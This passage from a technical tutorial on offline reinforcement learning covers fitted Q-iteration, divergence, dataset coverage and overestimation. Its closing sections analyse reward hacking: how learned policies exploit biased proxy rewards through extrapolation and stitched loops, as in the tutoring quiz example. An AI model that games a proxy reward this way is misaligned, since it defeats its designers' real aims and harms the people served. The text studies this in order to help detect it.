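where the double bars mean the root-mean-square difference over the data. In words, it is the error left by the best possible fit to the hardest update. Suppose the class in the two-state example allows weights from −1 to 1, and each state supplies half the records. The hardest updates are those of the two extreme weights. For the weight 1, the targets are 1.8 and 1.8, and the best allowed fit is the weight 1 itself, which misses them by 0.8 and −0.2. The inherent Bellman error is the root-mean-square of these two misses, about 0.58.

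In ordinary regression, a richer class fits at least as well, but enlarging a class can break completeness, because the class must also represent the updates of every function added to it. In the two-state example, a class that contains only the weight 0 is complete, since updating zero gives zero. Allowing all weights breaks completeness. Adding a second feature, so that each state's value can be set independently, restores it.

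Completeness also depends on the reward. Applying the Bellman update to the zero function gives r̂, so a complete class that contains the zero function must also contain r̂. Replacing one proxy reward with another can therefore break completeness even if the features and the data stay the same.

Jiang and Xie describe one family of problems, linear Markov decision processes, in which completeness holds for any policy. The reward and transition probabilities are linear in known features, so every update is too. Few designers can verify that a hospital or a video site has this structure. Zanette shows that partial completeness can be enough to value a fixed policy if the class contains the true Q-function. The part of the update that the class cannot represent shrinks as the estimate approaches the truth, so incompleteness increases the data needed instead of leaving a permanent error. This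 result applies to the estimate from fitted Q-evaluation only when the method converges.

### What a biased reward does

Suppose the log records a reward of 0.1 in both states, although the true reward is still zero. Exact value iteration on this proxy gives each state a value of 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. Fitted Q-evaluation converges to

w = 0.1 × (2 − p) / [4 − 3p − 0.9 × (4 − 2p)],

provided that *p* is below 1/3. The correct weight is 0, so the whole fitted weight is error.

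| Share of data from state 1 | Multiplier per round | Fitted weight | Estimate, state 1 | Estimate, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.924 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.953 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 2.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.987 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.080 | Diverges | – | – |

The bias in the reward is the same in every row. In a single round it adds 0.051 to the weight when *p* is 0.1 and 0.055 when *p* is 0.3. But each round also carries over most of the error from the round before. The total error is the one-round error divided by 1 minus the multiplier, so it is 13 times the one-round error in the first case and 78 times in the second. With exact updates, a reward error can grow by a factor of at most 10 at this discount factor. Here an error of 0.1 grows to 8.5 in state 2, a factor of 85.

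The multiplier does not depend on the reward. For a fixed policy and linear features, the reward determines where the fixed point is, while the data and the features determine whether the method reaches it and how much it amplifies a bias that the features cannot represent. If the biased rewards are −0.08 in state 1 and 0.02 in state 2, the exact proxy values are 0.1 and 0.2, which the weight 0.1 represents perfectly. The fitted weight is then 0.1 for every *p* below 1/3, so the regression adds nothing to the bias already in the proxy values.

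When *p* is above 1/3, a designer might skip the iterations and solve the fixed-point equation directly. At *p* = 0.5 the solution is a weight of −0.75, so the estimates for both states are negative even though the proxy is always positive. The equation has no solution at *p* = 1/3.

With several features, *w* becomes a list of weights and the multiplier becomes a matrix. Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025) write this matrix as γ × Σcov⁻¹ × Σcr in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. Σcov holds the average products of pairs of features within a record, and Σcr holds the average products of a record's features with those of the next state and action. If the fixed-point equation has a unique solution, the method converges from any starting weights if and only if every eigenvalue of the matrix has magnitude below 1.

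### What changes with a maximum over actions

When the update takes a maximum, the next action depends on the current estimates, so the multiplier can change from round to round. The reward then affects whether the method converges.

For example, suppose state 2 has a second action, which has feature 1 and also leads back to state 2. The estimates for the two actions are 2*w* and *w*, so the first is higher when *w* is positive and the second is higher when *w* is negative. If half the records have feature 1 and half have feature 2, the multiplier is 1.08 for positive weights and 0.54 for negative ones. A reward of *b* in every record adds 0.6*b* to the weight each round.

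With a reward of 0.1, no weight solves the fixed-point equation, and the weight grows without bound from any starting value. With a reward of −0.1, two weights solve it, −0.13 and 0.75. A run that starts at zero converges to −0.13, while one that starts above 0.75 diverges. The records cover every action in both cases, which differ only in the sign of the reward.

*A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes that, in general, with a maximum and linear features, there may be no fixed point or more than one. Lim and Lee (2025), in *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation*, prove that exactly one exists under certain conditions. They also give an example in which Q-learning, which updates its estimate a little after each record, converges under their main condition but produces a suboptimal policy. In other examples,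 Q-learning converges while value iteration with linear features does not, or the other way round.

A proof that an algorithm converges for a fixed policy is little evidence that it will converge when learning a new one. *The divergence of reinforcement learning algorithms with value iteration and function approximation* uses one simple artificial problem to prove that several standard algorithms can diverge when the policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value. Some of those algorithms provably converge when the policy is fixed. Choosing the maximum also tends to select actions whose values the learner has overestimated, a separate problem that arises from thin data.

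### Signs of divergence

The simplest check is whether the estimates are possible. If every reward lies between r_min and r_max, every true Q-value lies between r_min / (1 − γ) and r_max / (1 − γ). In the two-state example with a reward of 0.1, the upper limit is 1. The run with p = 0.3 converged, but its estimate of 8.5 for state 2 is above that limit and so must be wrong.

Designers can also record how much the estimates change in each round and divide each change by the one before. With exact updates, this ratio is at most γ if each round's change is measured as the largest change in any single estimate. A ratio that stays above 1 means the run is diverging. With a ratio just below 1, the run will converge slowly and amplify errors. At p = 0.3 the ratio is 0.987, and reducing the remaining error tenfold takes about 177 rounds, compared with 22 for exact updates.

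A third test separates the effect of the reward from that of the data. The designer sets every reward to zero, starts from nonzero estimates, and runs fitted Q-evaluation for a fixed policy. The true values are zero, so the estimates should shrink towards zero. If they grow, the cause is the combination of data and features, and correcting the proxy reward will not help. With linear features, the designer can instead compute the eigenvalues of Wu and colleagues' matrix, which contains no rewards.

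Results that get worse as the log grows are another sign. In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) tested fitted Q-evaluation on six standard simulated tasks. They used features from neural networks already trained on the same task, which should have helped. For a two-legged walking robot, they started with a million records from the policy they wanted to value, then added records from random behaviour. The added records were accurate, but the more they added, the larger the errors in the predicted values became. Their analysis gives the same explanation as the two-state example. Each round multiplies the noise left by earlier rounds by a matrix, and if that matrix expands the noise, the error grows geometrically.

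Passing these tests does not show that the policy is good. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning algorithms can settle on poor policies with no sign of it in the diagnostics. The tests also cannot detect a biased reward. With a separate table entry for each state, the biased two-state log gives estimates of exactly 1, which are within the limit, and a ratio of 0.9, which is also acceptable.

### Target networks

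Neural networks learn in many small steps, so in practice the regression in each round is rarely complete. Many programs compute the targets with a second copy of the network, called the target network. They keep it fixed for a number of steps while the main network learns, then replace it with the latest version. The usual explanation is that fixed targets make learning more stable.

Wu and colleagues show that this is only partly true for valuing a fixed policy with linear features. Replacing the target after every step gives temporal-difference learning, and holding it until the regression is complete gives fitted Q-evaluation. If the fixed-point equation has a unique solution and fitted Q-evaluation converges, then a method that holds the target for long enough also converges, given a small enough step size. But temporal-difference learning converges on some problems where fitted Q-evaluation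 does not, so holding the target for longer can make a stable method unstable. It can also make divergence worse when some features duplicate others.

In the two-state example, a target network only slows the divergence. With equal shares of data and a step size of 0.1, ten steps of temporal-difference learning raise the weight by 22%, or by 7.5% if the target stays fixed for those ten steps. The weight grows however long the target stays fixed, because even the complete regression multiplies it by 1.08.

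### Reweighting the records

Van der Laan and Kallus change only the weight of each record in the regression. They give more weight to the state-action pairs the policy visits often, so the weighted data match the policy's occupancy. To calculate this occupancy, they start from the states in the log, follow the policy, and discount later steps by a factor β. The updates then contract by a factor of γ/√β per round, for any β between γ² and 1. This doesn't require Bellman completeness.

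The proof uses the fact that when the policy takes one step from the occupancy, no pair's share of the distribution grows by more than a factor of 1/β. Looking one step ahead can therefore increase the average squared error by at most a factor of 1/β, and the root-mean-square error by at most a factor of 1/√β. Discounting multiplies the root-mean-square error by γ, and the regression, which now uses the same weights, cannot increase it.

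In the two-state example with equal shares of data and β = 0.9, the policy spends 5% of its discounted time in state 1. Reweighting reduces that state's share from 0.5 to 0.05, which lowers the multiplier from 1.08 to 0.91, so the method now converges. But with a reward bias of 0.1, it converges to a fitted weight of 0.57 instead of 0, because reweighting depends only on states and actions and cannot correct a reward.

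The weights are also hard to estimate. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, van der Laan and Kallus compared the two versions on 50 datasets of 25,000 records each. Reweighting gave a small but consistent gain, reducing the average error in the policy's estimated value from 6.00 to 5.15 and helping on 44 of the datasets. The method also needs some records of every pair that the policy visits, and its proof covers convex classes, which exclude ordinary neural networks.

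Reweighting is harder when the learner is still searching for the best policy, because the occupancy changes whenever the policy does. *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (2025) replaces the maximum with a smooth version whose temperature controls how strongly the best action dominates. Reweighting then makes the updates contract, but only near the solution. Changing the temperature gradually during training makes the updates converge from any starting estimate.

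### Penalties, limits and richer features

A designer can also keep the estimates small by penalizing large weights. Lim and Lee show that a strong enough penalty guarantees a solution. In the two-state example with equal shares of data, adding η × w² to the regression's average squared error makes the method converge if η is above 0.2. However, the fitted weight then depends on η. With a reward bias of 0.1, it is 1.5 when η is 0.3 and 0.19 when η is 1, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

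In *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration*, Lee and Ryu (2025) shrink the estimate after each round, since there is no discount factor to provide a contraction. They multiply it by k/(k + 2) after round k, so the shrinkage is strong at first and then fades. After K rounds, one part of their error bound is proportional to 1/K and another to K times the worst regression error. Running more rounds therefore helps only if the regressions are accurate enough. Their guarantee also requires data that cover the whole problem and a function class that is close to Bellman complete.

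Another option is to clip every estimate to the range that the rewards allow. *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (Lin, Miao and Zhang, 2026) does this for problems in which each action is a whole curve, such as a robot's path, and proves a bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best smooth policy. Clipping alone does not make the estimates correct. If the designer of the two-state example knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the upper limit is 10. With equal shares of data and a reward of 0.1, the estimate for state 2 rises to 10 and stays there, although its exact proxy value is 1. Many estimates at the limit are therefore a sign that clipping is hiding divergence.

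Richer features address the cause only if they bring the class closer to completeness. In the two-state example, giving each state its own value makes the method converge for any mixture of the two states. The estimates are 1 and 1, the values that the biased reward implies. Neural networks are much richer than a few features, but guarantees for them often rest on conditions that a fixed log does not meet. *On the Global Convergence of Fitted Q-Iteration with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization* (Gaur, Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2022) proves a guarantee for small networks, but its algorithm draws new samples in every round.

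One can also drop the rounds and search directly for the function with the smallest Bellman error, the gap between *f* and Tf. Jiang and Xie explain why minimising the squared gap in the records fails. Each record shows only one of the possible next states, so the squared gap also includes random variation between next states. This variation depends on *f*, so the search favours functions whose values vary little, even if they are wrong. A second regression can estimate the variation and subtract it, but that regression has to be able to represent Tf. If it uses the same function class as the search for *f*, the method needs Bellman completeness again.

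## Checking what the dataset covers

Fitted Q-iteration can produce a poor policy even when it converges and the rewards are correct, because the log may contain too few records of the actions that policy would take. We assume for now that every reward label is correct, to isolate the effect of having too little data, although outcomes can still vary by chance between patients.

### The concentrability coefficient

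The concentrability coefficient measures how much rarer a state-action pair is in the log than in a policy's own experience. For a policy π, it is

C_π = the maximum over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a),

where d^π is the policy's occupancy and μ(s, a) is the pair's share of the records. Suppose the clinic's log has 1,000 daily records: 900 days of waiting, 20 of treatment and 80 well days, because staff followed each treated patient for four more days. For the policy of treating at once, the ratios are as follows.

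| State and action | Share of records | Policy's occupancy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwell, wait | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Unwell, treat | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Well day | 0.08 | 0.90 | 11.25 |

The coefficient is 11.25. The log covers the policy worst on well days, where the policy spends most of its time, even though treatment has the fewest records. For the policy of always waiting, the coefficient is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. The coefficient is never below 1, and it is infinite if a policy ever takes an action that the log lacks.

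*Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) uses a stricter coefficient, C, the largest such ratio for any policy at any single time step. C is 50 for this log because a policy that treats at once is certain to treat on the first day, while only 2% of the records show treatment.

### The error bound for fitted Q-iteration

Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, showed how coverage limits the error of a closely related algorithm. They assumed a simulator that could generate a transition from any state. Chen and Jiang proved a bound for a fixed log whose records are independent draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy learned after k rounds falls short of the best return by at most

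2γᵏ V_max / (1 − γ) + 2√C × I(F) / (1 − γ)² + 2√C × e_n / (1 − γ)²,

plus a mixed term that never dominates. V_max is the largest possible return, I(F) is the inherent Bellman error of the function class, and e_n is the sampling error of one regression on n records:

e_n = 4.3 × V_max × √( ln(|F|² / δ) / n ),

where |F| is the number of functions in the class.

The term with γᵏ is the error from stopping too early. The clinic's rewards are at most 2 and its discount factor is 0.9, so V_max is 20 and this term is 400 × 0.9ᵏ. It drops below 0.1 after 79 rounds, whatever the log contains.

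The term with I(F) is the error due to a limited function class, and collecting more records of the same kind does not reduce it. It disappears if the class satisfies Bellman completeness. Poor coverage enlarges this term because a regression keeps its error small only on average over the log. Suppose the root-mean-square error over the clinic's records is 0.01. If the whole error falls on the 2% of records that show treatment, the error there is 0.01 × √50, or about 0.07, and it affects a policy as soon as the policy treats a patient.

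The last term is sampling error, which grows with C in the same way. Keeping it below a fixed fraction of V_max requires a number of records proportional to C/(1 − γ)⁴. Doubling C doubles the records needed, and raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies them by 10,000.

The bound is useful for comparing logs, but not for deciding how many records to collect. For a class of 1,000 functions and a 5% chance of failure, the clinic would need about 63 billion records to keep the sampling term below 2. But nothing in the example is random, so one record of each state-action pair would be enough to find the best policy.

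Later analyses need fewer records for the same reduction in sampling error. Halving the error takes about 16 times as many records in Munos and Szepesvári's analysis, but four times as many in Chen and Jiang's. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) reports a similar improvement.

Munos and Szepesvári also show that coverage depends on the environment as well as the log. They compute a separate coefficient for each number of steps into the future and take a discounted average, so gaps that a policy can reach only after many steps count for less. Random transitions help too, because they stop any policy from steering reliably into a rarely recorded state.

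### Covering every policy or only one

Chen and Jiang's coefficient requires all-policy coverage, meaning that the log must represent whatever any policy might do. Jiang and Xie explain why this is required even when the aim is to find one good policy. They split the learned policy's shortfall into two averages of the Bellman error, one over the best policy's occupancy and one over the learned policy's. The log must therefore cover the policy the algorithm chooses as well as good behaviour. Nobody knows before training which policy that will be, so the guarantee has to allow for all of them.

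In some environments, C is large for every possible dataset. Chen and Jiang describe a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different end point. With two actions and 20 steps, there are about a million end points. Each gives a reward of 1 with probability one half, except for one that gives it slightly more often. In any dataset, at least one end point gets no more than about a millionth of the records, so C is at least a million. Even an algorithm that could explore freely would need a number of records proportional to the number of end points.

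Other large problems are easier to cover. A robot that navigates by camera may never see the same image twice. But if the images come from 100 locations and the robot has four actions, Chen and Jiang's result implies that some mixture of policies produces a log with C of at most 400.

Single-policy coverage requires only that the log represent one good policy. Suppose a hospital has thousands of records of one effective drug and three records of each of 50 others. The log covers the policy of prescribing the effective drug, but not policies that prescribe the others. Jiang and Xie show that lower-confidence methods, which mark down poorly supported actions, can do nearly as well as any policy the log covers. Plain fitted Q-iteration does not mark these actions down, so its maximum over actions tends to select the drugs with the least reliable estimates.

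### Why the maximum overestimates

Suppose 25 actions all have a true value of 10, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 1. Every estimate is right on average, but the highest of the 25 averages 11.97. The upward bias is about 1.97 standard errors, compared with 0.56 for two actions and 2.51 for 100. Munos and Szepesvári state the general rule that the expected maximum of several sample averages is at least the maximum of their expected values.

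Uneven data make the problem worse. Suppose 24 of the actions have 100 records each, the last has one, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 5. The standard error is then 0.5 for each of the 24 and 5 for the last. The action with one record has the highest estimate about 42% of the time, and when it does, its estimate averages about 14.6. If its true value were 7 instead of 10, it would still have the highest estimate about 21% of the time, and choosing it would lower the expected outcome by 3.

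Fitted Q-iteration also carries the error backwards because it bootstraps, meaning that it uses estimates as targets. The highest estimate in one state becomes part of the target for the state before it. Suppose every state has 25 equally good actions, the records for each action add an independent error with a standard error of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. After one round, the highest estimate in a state is too high by 1.97 on average. After two rounds the excess is 1.97 + 0.9 × 1.97 = 3.74, and with more rounds it approaches 1.97 / (1 − 0.9) = 19.7.

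### Extrapolation error in neural networks

A neural network gives every action a value, including actions missing from the log. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called the unrealistic values that can result "extrapolation error". They gave three causes. The log may have nothing similar to the action, the few records of the action may misrepresent how often each next state follows, or the regression may fit common records well but fit those that matter to the new policy poorly.

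They demonstrated the problem on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, with an algorithm called DDPG. It trains one network to estimate values and another to choose the action with the highest estimate. They trained offline agents on three kinds of data:

- a million steps from an agent that added large random variations to its actions, to make the records diverse
- the records of an agent that was learning at the same time, so that both agents trained on identical data but only one controlled the robot
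- a million steps from a fully trained agent.

The offline agents did much worse than the agents that had collected the data in all three cases, and their value estimates were unstable or diverged. With identical data, the gap appeared in every trial. With expert data, the offline agent soon chose actions the expert never took, because the log contained no evidence against them. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) then tested existing algorithms on several Atari games, using data from a single policy, and they again did worse than that policy.

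Overestimation only partly explains the passive agent's failure. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the identical-data experiment on 57 Atari games. The passive agent, which did not choose what data to collect, generally failed to learn well, and on average it preferred a different action from the active agent in more than 75% of states. But it strongly and increasingly overestimated values in only about 12 of the games.

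To test the role of bootstrapping, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive agent on targets computed entirely from the active agent's estimates. This removed the overestimation, yet the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest of the four games they examined. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem, but that the main cause is a flexible network generalising wrongly from data that contain little information about actions other than the usual one.

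Their changes to the data support this explanation. When the active agent took more random actions, the passive agent's score rose relative to the active agent's. Making the game randomly repeat the previous action had little effect, since this did not add new choices to the records. Increasing the passive agent's store from one million records to four million mostly delayed the failure.

### Pretrained features

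The experiments with pretrained features mentioned earlier suggest that better features do not solve the generalisation problem. Wang and colleagues started with a million records from the trained policy they wanted to evaluate, then added either up to two million records of random behaviour or a million records from one of four weaker policies.

Random records increased the error even with a method that solves the fixed-point equation directly instead of running rounds of regression. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the predicted values.

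| Random records added | Hopper | Two-legged walker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 13.88 |
| 0.5 million | 9.38 | 32.73 |
| 1 million | 13.18 | 45.61 |
| 2 million | 16.86 | 67.78 |

The average true values were about 321 for Hopper and 337 for the walker, so the largest errors were about 5% and 20%. Whether errors of this size matter depends on how close the competing policies are in value. Wang and colleagues therefore checked, on six tasks, whether fitted Q-evaluation was accurate enough to tell the trained policy from each of the four weaker ones. In 19 of the 24 comparisons, the error was larger than the difference between the policies, and in nine the error exceeded 1,000. Four of the five exceptions were on HalfCheetah, a running-robot task.

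Ordinary coverage was good in these experiments. At least a third of every log came from the policy under study, so no state-action pair was more than three times rarer in the log than in data from that policy alone. Wang and colleagues also chose the strength of the regression's penalty by looking at the true error, which a designer with only a log cannot do. The function class is therefore the likely source of the error.

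### Limits that no algorithm can avoid

Good coverage and a class that contains the right Q-function are not enough to guarantee that even the best algorithm can learn a good policy from a reasonable number of records. Chen and Jiang conjectured this, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proved it. The paper constructs a family of problems with two actions, a coefficient C of at most 16 and only two candidate Q-functions. Every policy's true Q-function is one of the two. Even so, any algorithm needs a number of records at least proportional to the cube root of the number of states to guarantee a good policy. With 10¹⁸ states, which is few if each state is a camera image, the cube root is a million.

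The difficulty comes from what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage, where the log includes states that no policy can reach. The learner cannot tell these states from the reachable ones. Individual states rarely appear twice, so it cannot match the records of where an action leads with the records of what happens there. The extra states make the offline problem harder, though they would be irrelevant to an online learner.

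Foster and colleagues prove a second result for logs that come from real policies and so contain only reachable states. The number of records needed must grow with the number of states or exponentially with either C or the effective horizon. This bound is weaker for small problems because it never requires more than a constant times 2^(C/32) records. The factor 2^(C/32) is 4 when C is 64 and about a million when C is 640.

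Despite both results, offline learning can still work under stronger assumptions. Bellman completeness is enough, as the error bound above shows. Chen and Jiang also prove that a designer can replace Bellman completeness with a set of candidate models of the whole environment, as long as one of them is correct. Their proof does not provide a practical way to search such a set.

### Checks before deployment

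Designers can count the records of the action the new policy would choose in each state, or each group of similar states. They should count patients as well as records, because 500 records from five patients contain much less independent information than 500 records from 500 patients. Dividing the standard deviation of the outcomes by the square root of the count gives a rough standard error. If the policy's advantage over current practice is smaller than about two standard errors, chance could easily explain it.

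When states are too varied to count, designers can train a behaviour model to predict the recorded decision from the state, then look up the probability it gives to the new policy's choice. They should test the model on held-out records, since a smooth model may give 2% to a drug that no doctor ever prescribed. Even moderate probabilities multiply to a small one over a course of treatment. If doctors choose the policy's action 20% of the time at each of five steps, with each step independent, only about three patients in 10,000 will have received the policy's full course.

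**Density ratios.** Checking actions in recorded states can miss states that only the new policy would reach. To look for these, designers can simulate the policy in a model learned from the log and train a classifier to tell simulated state-action pairs from recorded ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each, a pair it rates 90% likely to be simulated has an estimated density ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, meaning that it is about nine times as common in the simulation as in the log. The largest estimated ratios indicate where coverage is weakest. However, as Jiang and Xie point out, the true coefficient depends on transition probabilities that the designer does not know, and the learned model is least reliable where records are scarce. A low estimated ratio is therefore weaker evidence of good coverage than a high one is of poor coverage.

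For linear features, a leverage score measures how far the point being predicted lies from the data. Suppose half of a log's records are at a dose of 10 mg and half at 20 mg, and the features are a constant and the dose. A dose of 15 mg has no records, so its density ratio is infinite, but its leverage score is only 1. A dose of 40 mg has a score of 26, so the standard error of a simple regression's prediction is about five times as large there as at 15 mg. The low score at 15 mg is a reason to trust the prediction only if the effect of the dose is close to linear.

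*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking coverage estimates before deploying a policy. If coverage is poor, designers should report a range for the policy's likely value and collect more data before deploying it. The survey also recommends testing the function class on held-out records by checking whether the Bellman error grows with the horizon. Wang and colleagues' experiments show why this separate test is needed, since their logs would have passed a check on density ratios.

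## How the learned policy comes to exploit the proxy

If the dataset has good coverage and the algorithm converges, the learner is likely to find the policy with the highest return under the proxy reward r̂. If r̂ is biased, that policy may have a low return under the true reward r. How much true return is lost depends on which policies visit the state-action pairs where r̂ is wrong.

### The loss in true reward

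Let J(π) be a policy's return in the true reward and Ĵ(π) its return in the proxy. Let π\* be the policy with the highest true return and π̂ the policy with the highest proxy return. Optimising the proxy loses J(π\*) − J(π̂) in true reward. Adding and subtracting the two proxy returns splits this loss into three parts:

J(π\*) − J(π̂) = [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle part is never positive, because no policy has a higher proxy return than π̂. Each return is the average reward under the policy's occupancy, divided by 1 − γ. Dropping the middle part therefore gives

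J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × [average of (r − r̂) under π\* + average of (r̂ − r) under π̂].

The first average measures how much the proxy underestimates reward where the best policy goes, and the second measures how much it overestimates reward where the learned policy goes. If the learned policy doesn't reach the highest proxy return, because of limited data or a poor function class, the shortfall adds to the bound.

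In the clinic that logs each waiting day as 2 instead of 1, the best policy is to treat at once, and the proxy is correct at every step of that policy. The learned policy waits forever, and the proxy overestimates its reward by 1 every day. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 10 × (0 + 1) = 10. The actual loss is 18 − 10 = 8, which is 2 less than the bound because waiting scores 2 more than treatment on the proxy.

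The two averages keep the signs of the errors, so they can cancel. If r̂ is too high by the same amount *b* everywhere and the task never ends, the averages are −*b* and +*b*, which sum to zero. This agrees with the earlier result that a constant offset is harmless in such tasks.

An underestimate can cause as large a loss as an overestimate. Suppose the clinic logs waiting days correctly but logs each well day as 0.5 instead of 2. Treatment then has a proxy return of 4.5 and waiting has a return of 10, so the learned policy waits, and the loss is again 8. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as the existence of a state-action pair whose proxy reward is far above its true reward. This definition excludes the clinic example but includes overestimates on pairs that no sensible policy would visit.

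Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, prove a related bound for a policy evaluated in a learned model of its environment, where both the rewards and the transitions may be wrong. The gap between the policy's true and modelled returns is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the average, under the policy's own occupancy, of

|r − r̂| + γ × R_max / (2(1 − γ)) × ‖P − P̂‖₁.

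Here R_max is the largest possible reward, P̂ is the modelled transition function, and the last factor is the sum of the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities. In the clinic, where the largest reward is 2, that factor is multiplied by 9. If the model moves a probability of 0.01 from one next state to another, the two errors add up to 0.02, which counts as much as a reward error of 9 × 0.02 = 0.18.

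### Why a low average error is no protection

Designers who judge a proxy by its average error on a sample of logged records can miss errors that a learned policy will exploit. Suppose r̂ is too high by 1 on 1% of the logged pairs and exact on the rest, so its average error on the log is 0.01. Under a policy that spends all its time on that 1%, the proxy's average error is 1. The policy's proxy return is then too high by 10 with a discount factor of 0.9, and by 100 with 0.99.

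The average error under a policy π is at most the concentrability coefficient C_π times the average absolute error on the log. If the policy visits only the faulty pairs, in the same relative proportions as the log, C_π is 100. With an average absolute error of 0.01 on the log, the bound is 100 × 0.01 = 1.

Optimisation makes this bad case more likely than chance would. The proxy reward equals the true reward plus the error, so a policy that maximises the proxy return maximises the sum of its true return and its accumulated error. Among policies with similar true returns, optimisation therefore favours those whose rewards are most overestimated. Dann and colleagues make the same point about learned simulators, which can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one transition that a policy can visit repeatedly. They prove that the gap between any policy's true and simulated returns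 is at most a constant times the highest return in an artificial problem where the reward at each step is the size of the simulator's error. A designer who can run new trials can therefore look for exploits by training a second policy to seek errors.

Their experiments show that a model with lower average error can be much less accurate where accuracy matters. On Pendulum, a standard simulated control task, they trained a model on data with few records from the regions where the dynamics change sharply. Ordinary training gave a root-mean-square error of 0.055 on average and 0.178 in those regions. When they kept adding data from places with large errors, the average error rose to 0.076, but the error in those regions fell to 0.081.

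In a separate test, Dann and colleagues trained policies entirely inside learned simulators and then ran them in the original environments. Policies from a conventionally trained simulator failed in three of four tasks, while policies from their own method were nearly optimal in all four. The two simulators each learned from a different million steps of fresh experience, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain a better training objective would bring on a fixed log.

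*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from the observation that a hand-written proxy reward can lead to a very poor policy even when correcting the reward on a few transitions would be enough to restore the best one. The difficulty is identifying those transitions before a policy exploits them.

### Extrapolation and stitching

An offline learner can't try out an exploit, but it can still learn one. It may extrapolate a high value to an action that isn't in the log, or combine recorded steps into a sequence that nobody carried out.

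Extrapolation can lead a policy to choose a harmful drug dose. Suppose a clinic has logged an average proxy reward of 1 at 10 mg and 2 at 20 mg, and a designer fits a straight line to predict rewards at other doses. The line gives 4 at 40 mg, so a policy that may choose any dose up to 40 mg chooses 40 mg, which could be toxic. As described earlier, the maximum in fitted Q-iteration selects overestimated actions in the same way, even if every recorded reward is true. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when the fitted function is a reward model trained on comparisons between responses, fewer or noisier labels make hacking more pronounced.

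*Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines stitching as combining segments of different recorded trajectories into a new trajectory. Fitted Q-iteration does this without any special step, because the target for an action includes the highest value in the next state, whichever trajectory that value came from. Stitching is usually an advantage, since it lets a policy outperform every trajectory in the log. With a biased reward, it can also build an exploit from steps that did little harm when people took them once.

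A stitched exploit is harder to notice in deployment than an extrapolated one. It can earn exactly the proxy score the learner predicted, because each step has an accurate proxy label and next state.

### An exploit assembled from two records

Suppose a tutoring program logs two sessions. In the first, a pupil starts in state s0, the program teaches a lesson for a reward of 0, and the pupil reaches state s1. The program then moves the pupil to the next topic, which ends the session and earns a reward of 2. In the second, a pupil starts in s1, takes an easy revision quiz, and is back in s1 when recording stops. The quiz earns a proxy reward of 1 for correct answers, but its true reward is 0 because the pupil learns nothing. The other rewards are correct.

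With a discount factor of 0.9 and a separate table entry for each action, fitted Q-iteration gives these values:

| Round | Teach (s0) | Move on (s1) | Quiz (s1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2.52 | 2 | 3.52 |
| Limit | 9 | 2 | 10 |

In the second round, the quiz's target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, the value of taking the quiz once and then moving on. By the third round, the quiz has the highest value in s1, so its target includes a second quiz, and each later round adds another. The final policy teaches the lesson and then repeats the quiz forever. Its value from s0 is 9 under the proxy reward and 0 under the true reward, while moving on after the lesson would have a value of 1.8 under both.

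No session in the log contains this behaviour. The first session has a proxy return of 1.8, all of it genuine, and the second has 1. Ranking whole sessions by proxy return would therefore put the better session first, and a program that copied the top session would teach well. The exploit appears only when the Bellman update uses the quiz record repeatedly.

Checks on the quantity of data do not reveal the fault. The quiz makes up a third of the logged steps and 90% of the learned policy's occupancy, so the policy's concentrability coefficient is only 2.7. If the log grew to 100,000 steps, including 1,000 quizzes, the average proxy error would drop to 0.01, but the learned policy would be the same. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that some offline algorithms stay so close to their data that they learn good policies from wrong rewards, but here the data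 include the harmful action.

A much smaller bias would have the same effect. Repeating the quiz earns a higher proxy return than moving on whenever its proxy reward exceeds 2 × (1 − γ), which is 0.2 here. Like the threshold for a constant offset, this threshold falls as the discount factor rises.

Adding up the rewards around every loop, as described earlier, can find such exploits if someone also judges whether repeating the loop has any real value. Another warning sign is a predicted return (here 9) far above the highest return of any recorded session (here 1.8). Legitimate stitching can also produce a large gap, so a gap is only a reason to investigate.

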